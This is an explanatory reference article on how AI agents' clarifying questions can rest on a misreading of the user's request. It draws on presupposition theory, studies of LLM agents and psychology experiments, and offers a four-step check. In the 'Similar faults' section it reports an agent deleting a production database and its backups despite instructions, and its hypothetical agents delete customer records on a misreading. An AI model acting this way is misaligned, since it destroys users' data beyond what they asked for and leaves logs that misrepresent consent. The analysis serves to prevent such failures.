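# Clarifying Questions That Assume a Mistaken Reading of the Request

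## How an answer can confirm a mistake the question contains

A clarifying question is one that somebody carrying out a request asks to find out what the requester wants, since people rarely write out everything they have in mind. AI agents, meaning language models that act on a user's behalf by editing files, running commands or changing databases, ask them for the same reason. The question usually helps, but sometimes the agent has already misunderstood the request and bases its question on the misunderstanding. The user answers what the agent asked, and the agent treats the answer as a sign that it had understood the request correctly.

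Suppose a user tells an agent: "Clean up the old customer records before Friday's mailing." The user wants the agent to merge duplicates and correct addresses, so that nobody gets the letter twice. The agent takes "clean up" to mean delete. Before touching the database it asks one question, which could be either of these:

- "How long should I keep a backup of the deleted records?"
- "Should I go back two years or five?"

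An attentive user will notice the word "deleted" in the backup question and reply that nothing should be deleted. The question about years doesn't reveal the mistake, because an agent correcting old addresses would also need to know how far back to look. So the user answers "five", and the agent deletes five years of customer records.

The backup question has a *premise in the wording* because its words show the mistaken assumption, so a user who reads carefully can catch it and object. The question about years has a *premise behind the question*. The agent holds the same mistaken assumption, but the words don't show it, so even careful reading won't catch it. Both labels are this reference's own.

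The agent first misreads the user's request. It then asks a question based on that misreading. The user answers the question as asked, which leaves the misreading uncorrected.

Wrong readings of this sort are common. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. In 26.95% of these episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, typically by picking a plausible version of a vague request. One agent, told to add pagination, built an infinite scroll when the developer meant pages to click through. The count leaves out misreadings that the developer never noticed or fixed by hand without complaining.

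An agent can ask a clarifying question and still ask about the wrong thing. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) examines failures of a system that asked a clarifying question before answering, and one source of error was asking about the wrong ambiguity. The question about years is an example. The user had left the date range open, but a different ambiguity mattered.

### Presupposition, common ground and accommodation

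A *presupposition* is an assumption built into a sentence that remains when someone negates the sentence or turns it into a question. "I'll keep a backup of the deleted records" and "I won't keep a backup of the deleted records" both presuppose a deletion, as does the agent's question about how long to keep a backup. "Should I go back two years or five?" presupposes that the job has a starting date, but not that anything will be deleted.

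*Common ground* is what the parties to a conversation take each other to accept. In the standard definition, from Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002), something is common ground in a group if everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. This happens all the time, though the definition sounds demanding. For example, when the lights go out on two people in the same room, it immediately becomes common ground that the lights have gone out.

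A speaker can be wrong about the common ground, and Stalnaker calls a conversation defective when the parties take different things for granted. Suppose Alice meets Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, and asks "How old is he?" The word "he" exposes the error, so Bob can say "It's a girl", or just answer with "she" and let Alice catch up. But Stalnaker notes that such a defect "may go unnoticed". If Alice instead asks "How old is the baby?", Bob truthfully says ten months, and Alice still thinks the baby is a boy. The backup question is like "How old is he?" because its wording exposes the mistake, while the question about years is like "How old is the baby?"

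*Accommodation* is accepting a presupposition without comment so that the conversation can go on. The term comes from Lewis's *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). If someone says that all Fred's children are asleep, listeners who didn't know he had children now assume he does. Lewis contrasts this with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules and the count stays at three. In conversation, the score tends to adjust so that whatever someone just said is acceptable, "provided that nobody objects".

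Most accommodation is harmless because the speaker is in a position to know whether the presupposition is true. In another of Stalnaker's examples, Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister. Bob had never heard of a sister, but he immediately accepts that Alice has one, since she would know. An agent asking about deleted records is in the opposite position, because its presupposition is a guess about what the user wants, and the user is the authority on that. The user's silence therefore looks informative, since we would expect the person who knows to correct a mistake.

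But accommodating something doesn't require believing it. In Stalnaker's example, Bob knows that the man's glass holds Perrier, but he lets a remark about "the man drinking a martini" pass because the drink is irrelevant. A user could likewise let "deleted" pass, perhaps assuming that the agent means the leftover copy from each pair of merged duplicates.

### Direct and corrective answers

A *direct answer* gives the kind of reply the question asks for and leaves the question's presuppositions unchallenged. A *corrective answer* rejects a presupposition. Kaplan's *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978) drew this distinction for computer systems that answered questions about a database. "Tuesday" is a direct answer to "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" A store assistant who knows that no department sells knives could truthfully answer "none" when asked which of the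 departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners. The corrective answer, "No departments sell knives", is more helpful.

Kaplan also explained why a direct answer can't help. If a question presupposes something, the question together with any of its direct answers entails it. For the backup question, "thirty days", "a year" and "don't bother keeping one" all entail that there will be deleted records, so the user has to refuse the question to correct the mistake. The user doesn't need to refuse the question about years, because neither "two" nor "five" entails a deletion.

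People do refuse questions or answer them indirectly. In *Why Ask?*, Hobbs and Robinson (1979) studied indirect answers in conversations about practical tasks. They distinguished replies that deny a presupposition from replies that address the questioner's larger goal. A user who answered the backup question with "I just don't want anyone getting two letters" would be giving the second kind of reply, and a good agent would notice that it doesn't fit with deleting anything.

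Kaplan held that cooperative speakers must correct a mistaken assumption when they detect one, and that failing to do so "will implicitly confirm the questioner's presumption". An agent relies on this convention when it takes "thirty days" as a go-ahead. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on the user having noticed the assumption and thought it worth correcting. Here the question left its premise unstated, so the user had nothing to notice.

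Kaplan was worried about the reverse situation, where a person asks and a machine answers. A user of a typical system of the time might ask which students had failed a course and be told none, then ask how many had passed and again be told none, and only then discover that nobody had taught the course that term. Kaplan's own system, CO-OP, checked the assumptions in a query whenever the query returned no results. Most later work has also studied mistaken assumptions on the user's side. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) lists tests of false presuppositions from Kaplan's paper to Drift-Bench, a recent benchmark that puts the false presupposition in the user's instruction. In the customer-records case, the machine asks the question, and the human has to correct the mistake without an automatic check like CO-OP's.

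### Similar faults

The most obvious way to mishandle an ambiguous request is to act on it without asking. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the whole production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, along with all the backups. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) adds that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless explicitly asked. The agent should have asked first, but asking would not have helped if the question assumed that the user wanted data deleted. If the agent had asked how far back to go, been told "five", and counted that as the explicit request, it would have followed the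 rule by its own reading and still deleted the data.

A loaded question, in the everyday sense, is meant to trap the person answering. "Have you stopped beating your wife?" has the same structure as the backup question, because both "yes" and "no" accept the question's assumption. (Kaplan used the term more widely, to cover honest questions that contain a false assumption.) The two questions differ in the asker's intent, which affects how people respond. When Alexinus asked the philosopher Menedemus whether he had stopped beating his father, Menedemus corrected the assumption by replying that he had neither beaten him nor stopped. Menedemus was dealing with an opponent, whereas a user who gets a polite question from software meant to help has much less reason to be on guard.

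A leading question favours one of its own answers, as in "You'd like those old records deleted, wouldn't you?" That is poor practice, but it at least lets the user reject the deletion by answering "no". The backup question favours neither of its answers, a month or a year. Someone checking an agent's questions for bias could easily pass it as neutral, even though both answers assume the wrong reading.

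### How asking can leave things worse

Asking questions can fix misreadings. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), an agent had to turn a written engineering brief into a structural design problem that a solver could check, and letting it ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings. But it also asked 45 questions whose answers were already in the briefs. When the researchers let it ask only about items it had tagged as assumed, the needless questions stopped, but it didn't ask about the tagged items either, and lost three correct outcomes as a result. Permission to ask is therefore useful, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will question its own assumptions.

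When an agent's question rests on a wrong reading, the answer can make the agent more confident without making it any more likely to be right. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the user wants a deletion. Users who want one always answer the backup question directly, and nine in ten of those who don't would object. A direct answer should then raise the agent's estimate to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), or about 96%. If only three in ten would object, the estimate should rise only to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7), or about 77%. For the question about years, both groups are about equally likely to say "five", so the estimate should stay at 70%. An agent that treats every direct answer as confirmation is in effect assuming that its question always gives users who want something else a reason to object, and that they nearly always do so.

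There is decent evidence that models handle this kind of updating badly. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two older Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, by giving them the same information in different orders. When the clarification came after the ambiguous request instead of before it, success fell from 50.0% to 42.8% for Pro and from 55.4% to 45.7% for Flash. The paper suggests that the model commits early to one hidden interpretation and then treats whatever the user adds as a refinement of it. It also concedes that order effects can overlap with a model's tendency to favour recent text, so these figures alone don't prove that explanation. Still, the users in the study explicitly contradicted the wrong interpretation, whereas the user who says "five" only gives the agent a detail that fits its plan to delete.

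*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) comes closest to measuring the effect on confidence itself. It found that a small Llama model was more overconfident in its second reply than in its first, after critical messages from the user. A direct answer to a mistaken question is friendlier than criticism, so we can still only guess how much it inflates an agent's confidence.

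Answering clarifying questions may also make users check the result less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before recommending anything. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a stated requirement. People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged, compared with 39%. They also felt that the assistant had understood them better.

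Participants who had answered questions accepted flawed recommendations 60% of the time when the error lay in a part of the decision that a question had touched, and 43% of the time when it lay elsewhere. For example, a participant might say they wanted to install the lock themselves, and get a plan for doing so with a lock that would arrive after the deadline. Seeing their answer reflected in the plan seems to have reassured people. Zheng and colleagues point out that these parts of the recommendation also matched what the person had just chosen, so a better fit may explain some of the gap. The experiment doesn't test questions with a false premise, because its questions were sound and the errors were planted in the recommendations afterwards. But it does suggest that the user who said "five" will check less carefully when the agent reports that it has cleaned up five years of records, and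 that report is the last easy chance to catch the mistake.

The question also makes the log misleading. If the agent had deleted the records without asking, anyone investigating would find a request to clean up followed by a deletion, and would see whose mistake it was. Because the agent asked, they find a request, a question about scope, a clear answer from the user, and a deletion of exactly that scope. A manager skimming the log, or another agent picking up the job, will probably conclude that the user consented to the deletion, though it is doubtful that they did.

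## Finding what a question takes for granted

The agent in the customer-records example could have caught its mistake by checking its question before sending it. An agent, or a person reviewing its questions, can run this four-step check on a draft:

1. Write out the direct answers as full sentences and find what all of them entail.
2. Look for words and constructions that carry presuppositions.
3. Imagine the user replying "Hey, wait a minute" and see which objections would make sense.
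4. Take each plausible reading of the request in turn and ask whether the same answer would lead to different actions.

Steps 1 to 3 find premises in the question's wording. Step 4 finds premises behind the question, like the one in "Should I go back two years or five?" A premise may be correct, so the checker still has to compare it with what the user asked for.

### Step 1: List the answers

Linguists often model a question as the set of its possible answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* describes Hamblin's 1973 version, in which a question sets up a choice between the propositions that answer it. Karttunen's 1977 version keeps only the true answers, but the difference isn't important here. In Hamblin's version, "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" is the pair of answers "There was a quorum at the meeting" and "There was no quorum at the meeting".

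Under Belnap and Steel's 1976 definition, a question presupposes any statement that must be true for the question to have a true answer. Neither answer about the quorum can be true unless there was a meeting, so the question presupposes that there was one.

If a question's direct answers are A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, the question has a true answer when "A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ" is true. That "or" sentence entails a statement P (meaning that P must be true if the sentence is) exactly when each answer entails P. So we can find the question's presuppositions by listing its direct answers and looking for what they all entail.

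The yes-or-no question "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes a meeting because both answers do, even "There was no quorum at the meeting." A university course page, *Presuppositions of Questions and Commands*, gives the rule that if every direct answer presupposes something, the question does too. Without this rule, the question would presuppose nothing, since in textbook logic "there was a quorum or there wasn't" is true whatever happened. A checker should therefore count what each answer takes for granted as well as what it states.

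The answers have to be full sentences, because "thirty days" entails nothing by itself. The answers to the backup question include "Keep a backup of the deleted records for thirty days" and "Keep a backup of the deleted records for a year", and all of them entail a deletion. The answers to the question about years are "Go back two years" and "Go back five years", which entail only that the job has a starting date.

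It isn't always obvious which replies belong on the list. Someone who asks "Who is coming for dinner tonight?" might hear "Paul is coming", "Some girls from my class are coming" or "I don't know". Hamblin and Karttunen count only the reply about Paul, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes them for giving no clear criterion for excluding the others. For the backup question, the borderline reply is "Don't keep one". The question presupposes the deletion whether or not that counts as a direct answer, but if it doesn't count, the question also presupposes that there will be a backup. The checker can therefore leave out doubtful answers and accept a slightly longer list of premises to examine.

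An agent listing answers to the question about years may well write "Delete the last five years of records". This is strictly a mistake, because "delete" isn't in the question, but it is useful because it shows that the agent filled in its answer with a word the user never saw.

### Step 2: Look for presupposition triggers

Linguists call words and constructions that carry presuppositions *triggers*. The list in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) is long, and its authors call it only a small sample. These are the ones most likely to matter in an agent's questions:

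| Trigger | Agent's question | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Definite description ("the …") | Where should I file the signed contract? | There is a signed contract |
| "Wh" word | Which supplier should I drop? | The user wants to drop a supplier |
| Verb of change | Should I stop the nightly export? | A nightly export is running |
| Factive verb (such as "know" or "regret") | Does the client know that we're dropping the app? | We're dropping the app |
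| "Again" | Should I email the applicants again? | Somebody has emailed them before |
| Clause with "before" or "after" | Should I warn staff before I close their accounts? | The agent will close staff accounts |
| List of options | Should the refund go to the card or to store credit? | There is a refund, and one of the two options is right |

Lists of options deserve extra attention because agents use them so often. "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" can be a yes-or-no question, to which "no" is a direct answer. It can also be a request to pick a country, which presupposes that Jones lives in one of the three. When an agent shows the options as buttons, only the second reading is possible, unless one of the buttons lets the user reject them all.

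Negation is the usual test for whether a phrase carries a presupposition, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends trying other changes too, because negation alone can mislead. Both "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "Is the pie tasty?" suggests that they haven't. The deletion in the backup question is still presupposed in "Maybe I'll keep a backup of the deleted records" and "If I keep a backup of the deleted records, we'll need more storage".

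Searching for triggers also produces false alarms. The question "If you want anything deleted, how long should I keep the deleted records?" contains the trigger "the deleted records", but the "if" clause stops the question from presupposing a deletion.

The bigger problem is that many presuppositions have no trigger. In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected questions with false presuppositions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They sorted a random 50 by type, and 44% rested on a false belief about something's properties or about how two facts were related. They describe both types as very implicit. For example, one person asked how martial artists can punch a cement block without breaking their hand. The question assumes that the blocks are strong, but according to the top comment they aren't. No single word signals this assumption. We infer it because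 otherwise there would be little reason to ask.

### Step 3: Try "Hey, wait a minute"

This test comes from von Fintel's *Would you Believe It?* (2004). *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* explains it with the sentence "I'm picking my guru up at the airport." A listener could sensibly reply, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know you had a guru." It would be silly to reply, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know you were picking him up", because the point of the sentence was to tell the listener that. The sentence presupposes that the speaker has a guru and asserts that the speaker is picking him up at the airport.

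The test needs a small change for an agent's questions, because what matters is what the user wants. The objection becomes "Hey, wait a minute, I never asked for that." A user could sensibly answer the backup question with "Hey, wait a minute, I never asked you to delete anything." The same reply to "Should I go back two years or five?" would be baffling, because nobody has mentioned deleting anything.

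The test also picks up asides that some linguists wouldn't count as presuppositions. If the agent asks, "Should I compress the old records, which nobody uses any more, or leave them as they are?", the user could well say, "Hey, wait a minute, the sales team uses them every day." This is useful for checking questions, because a mistaken aside can do as much damage as a mistaken presupposition.

This step is worth running even when steps 1 and 2 have already found the premise, because it shows how easy it is to object to the premise. If the checker can't think of a natural objection, a busy user probably won't either.

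### Step 4: Try the same answer on another reading

Step 4 starts from the request instead of the question. If the user answers "five", an agent that reads "clean up" as "delete" removes five years of records, while an agent that reads it as "correct" fixes those records. The same answer leads to different actions, so the question has a hidden premise.

A question that asks which reading is right passes this step. If the agent asks whether to delete the records or correct them, and the user says "correct them", the agent will correct them whichever reading it started with. A question also passes if the reading it assumes differs from the user's only in ways that don't affect the work. It doesn't matter whether the user imagined the agent correcting each address in place or overwriting it with a corrected copy, if the result is the same.

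This test is strict. It flags nearly any question about a detail that an agent asks while an important ambiguity is unresolved, including questions it does need answered, such as how far back to go. A flagged question may still be worth asking, but the answer will settle only the detail. The agent still won't know which reading of the request is right, so it can't start work based on that answer alone.

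The weak point is the list of readings. An agent that has never considered that "clean up" might mean "correct" won't list that reading, so the question about years will pass. It would probably help to have someone else write the list, either a person or a second model that sees the request but not the agent's plan. Steps 1 to 3 don't have this weakness, because even an agent that has thought of only one reading can find the word "deleted" in the backup question.

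### Five questions checked

The table applies the check to both questions from the customer-records example and to three others. Tang and colleagues saw an agent misread the pagination request, but the question about it is invented.

| Request | Agent's question | Taken for granted (steps 1 and 2) | Natural objection (step 3) | Same answer, two readings (step 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up the old customer records | How long should I keep a backup of the deleted records? | The agent will delete records ("the deleted records") | "I never asked you to delete anything" | "Thirty days": delete the records and keep a copy, or merge duplicates and keep a copy of the leftovers |
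| Clean up the old customer records | Should I go back two years or five? | The job starts two or five years back (list of options) | None about deleting | "Five": delete five years of records, or correct them |
| Add pagination to the product list | How many products should I load at a time? | Products load in batches ("how many", "at a time") | None about scrolling | "Twenty": put twenty on each page, or add twenty more as the shopper scrolls |
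| Fix the login page | Should I restore the old login page today or after the release? | The old page is coming back ("restore") | "I don't want the old page back" | "Today": bring back the old page, or repair the current one |
| Summarise this report for the board | Should the summary be one page or two? | There will be a summary of one or two pages ("the summary", list of options) | "I only wanted a paragraph" | "One": write a one-page summary on any likely reading |

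The summary question takes a summary for granted, which is fine because the user asked for one. Its only risk is the list of options, but a user who wants a paragraph can easily say so. The pagination question is the most worrying because it sounds competent and any web developer might ask it. Step 4 is the only step that catches it.

### Topic and preference

Conversation analysts study recordings of real talk in close detail, and their account of questions includes two things the four steps leave out. On this account, a question sets a topic, carries presuppositions and favours some answers over others. *Taking the history* (Boyd and Heritage, 2006) applies the account to the questions doctors ask about a patient's medical history.

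Cox (2023), in *Invoking Uncertainty*, repeats a good example from this literature, the question "What kind of contraception do you use?" It presupposes that the patient uses contraception, is sexually active, can have children and doesn't want to get pregnant. Unless she objects, her answer accepts all four. Step 1 would find only the first, because "I take the pill" doesn't entail the rest; she might take it for her skin. The other three are beliefs that make the question seem worth asking, much like the agent's belief that the user wants a deletion.

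*Resisting wh-questions in business coaching*, from the same literature, uses Clayman and Heritage's idea of "depth of embeddedness" to describe how hard a presupposition is to reject. A presupposition is deeply embedded if the person can't reject it and still answer the question. By that measure, the backup question's presupposition about deletion is deeply embedded.

A premise that a question's wording barely shows is hard for a user to catch, but people do sometimes correct one. Cox recorded families at a hospital where children stayed overnight for brain monitoring. A nurse asked one mother whether "they" had said they were just watching her son to see what was happening. The nurse assumed that the doctor had decided on the test. The mother said, "I requested this," and the nurse replied, "Oh."

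A question's topic matters because it directs the user's attention. "Should I go back two years or five?" makes the user think about dates rather than what "clean up" means in the request. Modelling the question as a set of answers doesn't capture this effect. A reviewer can account for it by asking whether the question's topic is the part of the request that most needs settling.

Preferences can be just as subtle. InSight+'s *asking the right question for the patient in front of you* points out that the word "any" makes "do you have any heart problems" more likely to get a "no". An agent that asks "Any objection to my going back five years?" makes the same word choice, and none of the four steps would catch it.

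### How well models check presuppositions

Agents ask too many questions for people to check them all, so a model will have to do most of the checking. It shouldn't rely on noticing problems in passing. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) gave three older models 1,104 German questions, three times each. Each question presupposed that a politician had done something at another party's conference, such as holding a language course there. The questions used standard presupposition triggers, and the presupposed claims were meant to be blatantly false. GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 84.08% of its replies, Llama-3-8B in 15.55% and Mistral-7B in 2.44%.

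Telling a model to look for false presuppositions helps it catch them, but can also lead it to correct questions that have none. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested the main methods on four sets of questions, including one about cancer and one built from Wikidata facts. Some methods asked the model whether the question contained a false assumption, while others had it list the presuppositions and check each one against documents. The models were Gemini 3 Flash and several small open ones. Gemini 3 Flash also scored all the replies, including its own, from 1 to 5. A reply earned a 5 if it clearly corrected a false presupposition, or if it answered an ordinary question without trying to correct anything.

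The methods that did better on false presuppositions nearly always did worse on ordinary questions. The tradeoff was starkest on the cancer questions. When Gemini 3 Flash answered directly, without documents to consult, it got full marks on 29% of the questions with a false presupposition and on all of the ordinary ones. When it first had to decide whether the question contained a false assumption, it got full marks on 92% of the questions with a false presupposition but only 5% of the ordinary ones, because it "corrected" almost everybody.

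To see which behaviour would serve real users better, Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from logs of people using chatbots, and found that about 13% had a false presupposition. They weighted the marks accordingly:

overall score = 0.13 × (average mark on false-presupposition questions) + 0.87 × (average mark on ordinary questions)

For the two examples above, this is about 4.6 for simply answering and 1.7 for checking first. Simply answering was also the best method overall in the study. On these cancer figures, checking first would do better only if about 60% of questions had a false presupposition.

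The researchers traced the problem to judging whether presuppositions are true. They gave models presuppositions already written out and asked only whether each was true or false. On the cancer set, Gemini 3 Flash without documents judged 93 of the 100 false ones correctly, but only 38 of the 116 true ones. When it reasoned before answering, it got only 25 of the true ones right. It did much better on the Wikidata set with web search, getting 93.7% of the false ones and 76.3% of the true ones right. In 2022, Yu and colleagues had similarly found that models were moderately good at finding presuppositions but struggled to tell whether they were true.

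These were all users' questions about facts, so the numbers don't transfer directly to an agent checking its own questions. Listing answers and spotting triggers works much the same way whoever asked the question, so a model can probably do steps 1 and 2 reasonably well. Judging the assumptions it finds is different, because the evidence is a short request that the model already has. It only has to check whether the user asked for a deletion, which requires no knowledge of cancer.

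That sounds easier, but the agent may be too quick to accept presuppositions, whereas the models in the study were too quick to reject them. An agent that has read "clean up" as "delete" will probably accept "the user wants records deleted" too readily, because its judgement rests on the same misreading as its question. This is a guess, since none of these studies tested it or anything like step 4, but it is still a good reason to give the check to a model that hasn't seen the agent's plan.

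The consequences of errors are different too. The overall score treats a needless correction as equal to a missed falsehood. For a draft question, a false alarm leads to a second look or perhaps one more question to the user, while a miss could lead to the loss of five years of customer records. An agent about to delete something should therefore accept far more false alarms than a chatbot answering questions. That tolerance has limits, as shown by the engineering agent that asked 45 questions already answered in its briefs.

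Anyone building such a check should tune it on ordinary questions as well as those with false presuppositions. Wang and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the prompt for Gemini 3 Flash. When they tuned the prompt only on cancer questions with false presuppositions, the model without documents got full marks on 97% of those questions and 21% of ordinary ones. When they tuned it on both kinds, the model got full marks on 50% and 96%, about the same overall score as simply answering.

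For an agent's own questions, it may also help to ask the model to quote the words in the request that support each presupposition, rather than just answer "true" or "false". For the summary question, it can quote "Summarise this report". For the backup question, the best it can find is "clean up", which a reviewer can see doesn't have to mean "delete".

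## Why people answer instead of correcting the question

An agent wouldn't need to check its questions so carefully if users reliably objected to the ones that misread their request. Since the 1970s, psychologists and survey researchers have asked people questions with false or one-sided premises, and a large share of people answer without objecting. It is harder to explain why. Users know what they asked for, so they should object much more often than people in these studies if the cause is not knowing the facts, but they may object no more often if the cause is not noticing the premise.

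### Premises that turn up in memory

In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, Loftus (1975) showed 150 students a short video of a car accident and gave them ten questions about it. One was how fast a white sports car was going on a country road. For half the students, this question included the words "when it passed the barn", although the video had no barn. A week later, 17.3% of those students said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of the others.

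To test whether any mention of a barn would have had the same effect, Loftus showed another 150 students a film shot from inside a car that hits a baby carriage. Some then answered questions that presupposed things missing from the film, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" Others answered direct questions about the same things, such as whether they had seen a school bus, and the rest were asked neither. A week later, everyone answered the direct questions. The share of "yes" answers was 29.2% after false presuppositions, 15.6% after direct questions and 8.4% after neither. The difference between the last two figures could have been due to chance.

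Loftus suggests that people who accept the premise add a barn to their mental picture of the scene to answer the question, and later remember that picture. Presuppositions are effective at causing this because they introduce information without drawing attention to it. In an earlier experiment by Loftus and Zanni, students who had watched a film of a crash were more likely to report a broken headlight if they were asked about "the broken headlight" instead of "a broken headlight".

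A false premise in a question can also shift a person's memory partway toward it. In a study by Loftus, forty students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class, then answered a question about the leader of either "the four demonstrators" or "the twelve demonstrators". A week later, students asked about four demonstrators remembered 6.4 on average, while those asked about twelve remembered 8.85. Only one in ten students repeated the false number, and the gap between the groups remained when Loftus excluded them.

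A user who answers the backup question could likewise come to remember approving a deletion. This is speculation, but if it happened, the mistake would be harder to trace because the user's memory would match the log.

The students in these experiments had little basis for objecting to the question, because they had watched a brief video once and couldn't be sure there was no barn. A better comparison for a user would be someone who knows the relevant fact and still doesn't use it.

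### Errors people miss despite knowing better

In 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people say "two", although in the Bible Noah built the Ark. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that people in the 1981 study gave the usual answer to 52.3% of the wrong questions, even though they knew the right facts and had been warned that some questions might be wrong. When people instead judged a statement that began with "Moses", the rate fell to 26.5%. When the experimenters replaced Moses with Nixon, nobody was measurably fooled.

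Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with 914 people in total. Each person got 40 multiple-choice trivia questions, half of which contained a wrong name or word. One of the four options was always that the question couldn't be answered. In the first experiment, students still chose the answer that ignored the error 49% of the time. In the second, Americans recruited online did so 53% of the time.

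The second experiment also tested people's knowledge afterwards, with questions such as which biblical figure took the animals onto the Ark. Excluding the items each person got wrong reduced the average rate of missed errors only from 54% to 52%, so ignorance explains very little of the effect.

Extra time doesn't fix the problem either. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, had 100 Americans answer each question twice. They had to give the first answer within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, but had unlimited time for the second. They caught 20.4% of the errors in the questions the first time and 35.9% the second. They answered 89.1% and then 92% of ordinary questions correctly, so they could do the task.

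Beucler and colleagues also asked people how confident they were. In their quick answers, people averaged 90% confidence when they got an ordinary question right, but 72% when they missed an error in the question. The researchers conclude that people often sense something is off even when they don't catch the error. But if a user feels this unease and still types only "thirty days", the agent receives no sign of it.

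### Opinions on invented issues

Survey researchers have long worried that people will give an opinion on anything, so some tested this by asking about obscure or invented issues. *Judgement in a Social Context* (Schwarz, 1993) reports that about 30% to 50% of respondents typically give an opinion on an issue the researcher has made up. The traditional explanation was that people don't want to look ignorant, so they pick an answer at random.

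Schwarz's more charitable explanation is that asking about an issue implies that it exists, so people use whatever clues they have to work out what it probably is, and then give a real opinion about that. In one experiment, Schwarz and two colleagues asked German students for their view of an "educational contribution", without saying what it was. Some students had just estimated tuition fees at American universities, while others had estimated how much the Swedish government pays its students. Estimating the Swedish payments made students more favourable to the "contribution", and when the researchers asked what the term meant, the students' definitions drew on the estimation question they had just answered.

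The students in this experiment had sensible opinions about something the researchers hadn't defined, so their answers weren't random. But anyone who saw only the ratings couldn't tell what the students thought they were rating.

An agent can easily create the same problem with a technical term. Suppose it asks, "Should I do a soft cleanup or a hard one?" In databases, a soft delete hides a record but keeps it, while a hard delete removes it for good. A user who wants addresses corrected may never have heard of either. They will probably take "soft" to mean something like a light tidy-up of the addresses, and choose that. The agent then hides customers from Friday's mailing, while both it and the user think they agreed on what to do.

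### Answers that make the premise look true

A person can answer a question honestly and still provide evidence for a premise that doesn't fit them. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, recorded interviews in which one student questioned another. Each interviewee answered two sets of questions, one meant to draw out signs of extroversion and the other signs of introversion. The first included questions like "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?", and the second included questions about times the person had felt left out. Most people can answer either kind, because nearly everyone has been sociable at times and shy at others.

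Other students then listened to one set and rated how extroverted the interviewee was on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings averaged 5.25 after the questions about extroversion and 3.66 after those about introversion, although the same women had answered both. Students who heard no interview gave an average rating of 4.40.

Some listeners heard only the questions, and these alone shifted their ratings, to 4.98 and 3.77. They seem to have assumed that the interviewer had a reason for asking. In a second experiment, Swann and colleagues told some listeners that the interviewer had drawn the questions at random from a fishbowl. The effect disappeared among those who heard only the questions. But listeners who also heard the answers took them at face value, even though they knew the questions had been chosen at random, and rated the interviewee 4.76 after one set and 3.81 after the other.

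An agent that asks a question based on a guess is in a similar position. Even if it remembers that it was guessing, it could still treat the answer as evidence that it guessed right. A manager who reads the log later has the same problem. In the first experiment, students who heard only the questions noticed the bias, but those who also heard the answers rated the questions as no more biased than students who had heard nothing did.

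Swann and colleagues reanalysed 40 interviews from an earlier study to see how often people accept this sort of premise. Each interview contained 8 to 12 leading questions, about half of which assumed a trait the person didn't have. People accepted the premise 97% of the time, whether or not it fitted them. Swann once saw a rare exception, when an interviewer asked a very introverted person how they livened up parties and the person replied that they had never been to one.

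Most of these premises were partly true of everyone, so the 97% figure doesn't measure how often people accept plain falsehoods. It is more relevant to a question like "Should I go back two years or five?", which a user can also answer honestly whichever reading of the request is right.

Answering can also affect how people see themselves. Swann and colleagues describe an unpublished study in which people who had answered ten questions about introversion later described themselves as more introverted than people who had answered ten about extroversion. The effect disappeared within several days. A user who started with only a vague idea of what to do with old records might be influenced in the same way, and an agent could easily act before the effect faded.

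### Five explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people answer instead of objecting. Each predicts that something different would help:

| Explanation | Why the person answers | What should produce more corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow matching | The wrong word is close enough to the right one that they don't notice | A wrong word that is further from the right one |
| Trust | They assume the asker knows the facts | An asker who seems biased or poorly informed |
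| Politeness | They notice the error but overlook it to be cooperative | Clear permission to object |
| Effort of correcting | They notice the error, but objecting takes more work than answering | An objection that takes one click |
| Satisficing | They do just enough thinking to produce an acceptable answer | More time or a bigger reward |

The survey researcher Jon Krosnick developed satisficing as an explanation for careless answers to questionnaires. It overlaps with shallow matching, since someone who thinks less will notice less. But satisficing treats effort as a choice, so people should be able to do better when they have a reason to.

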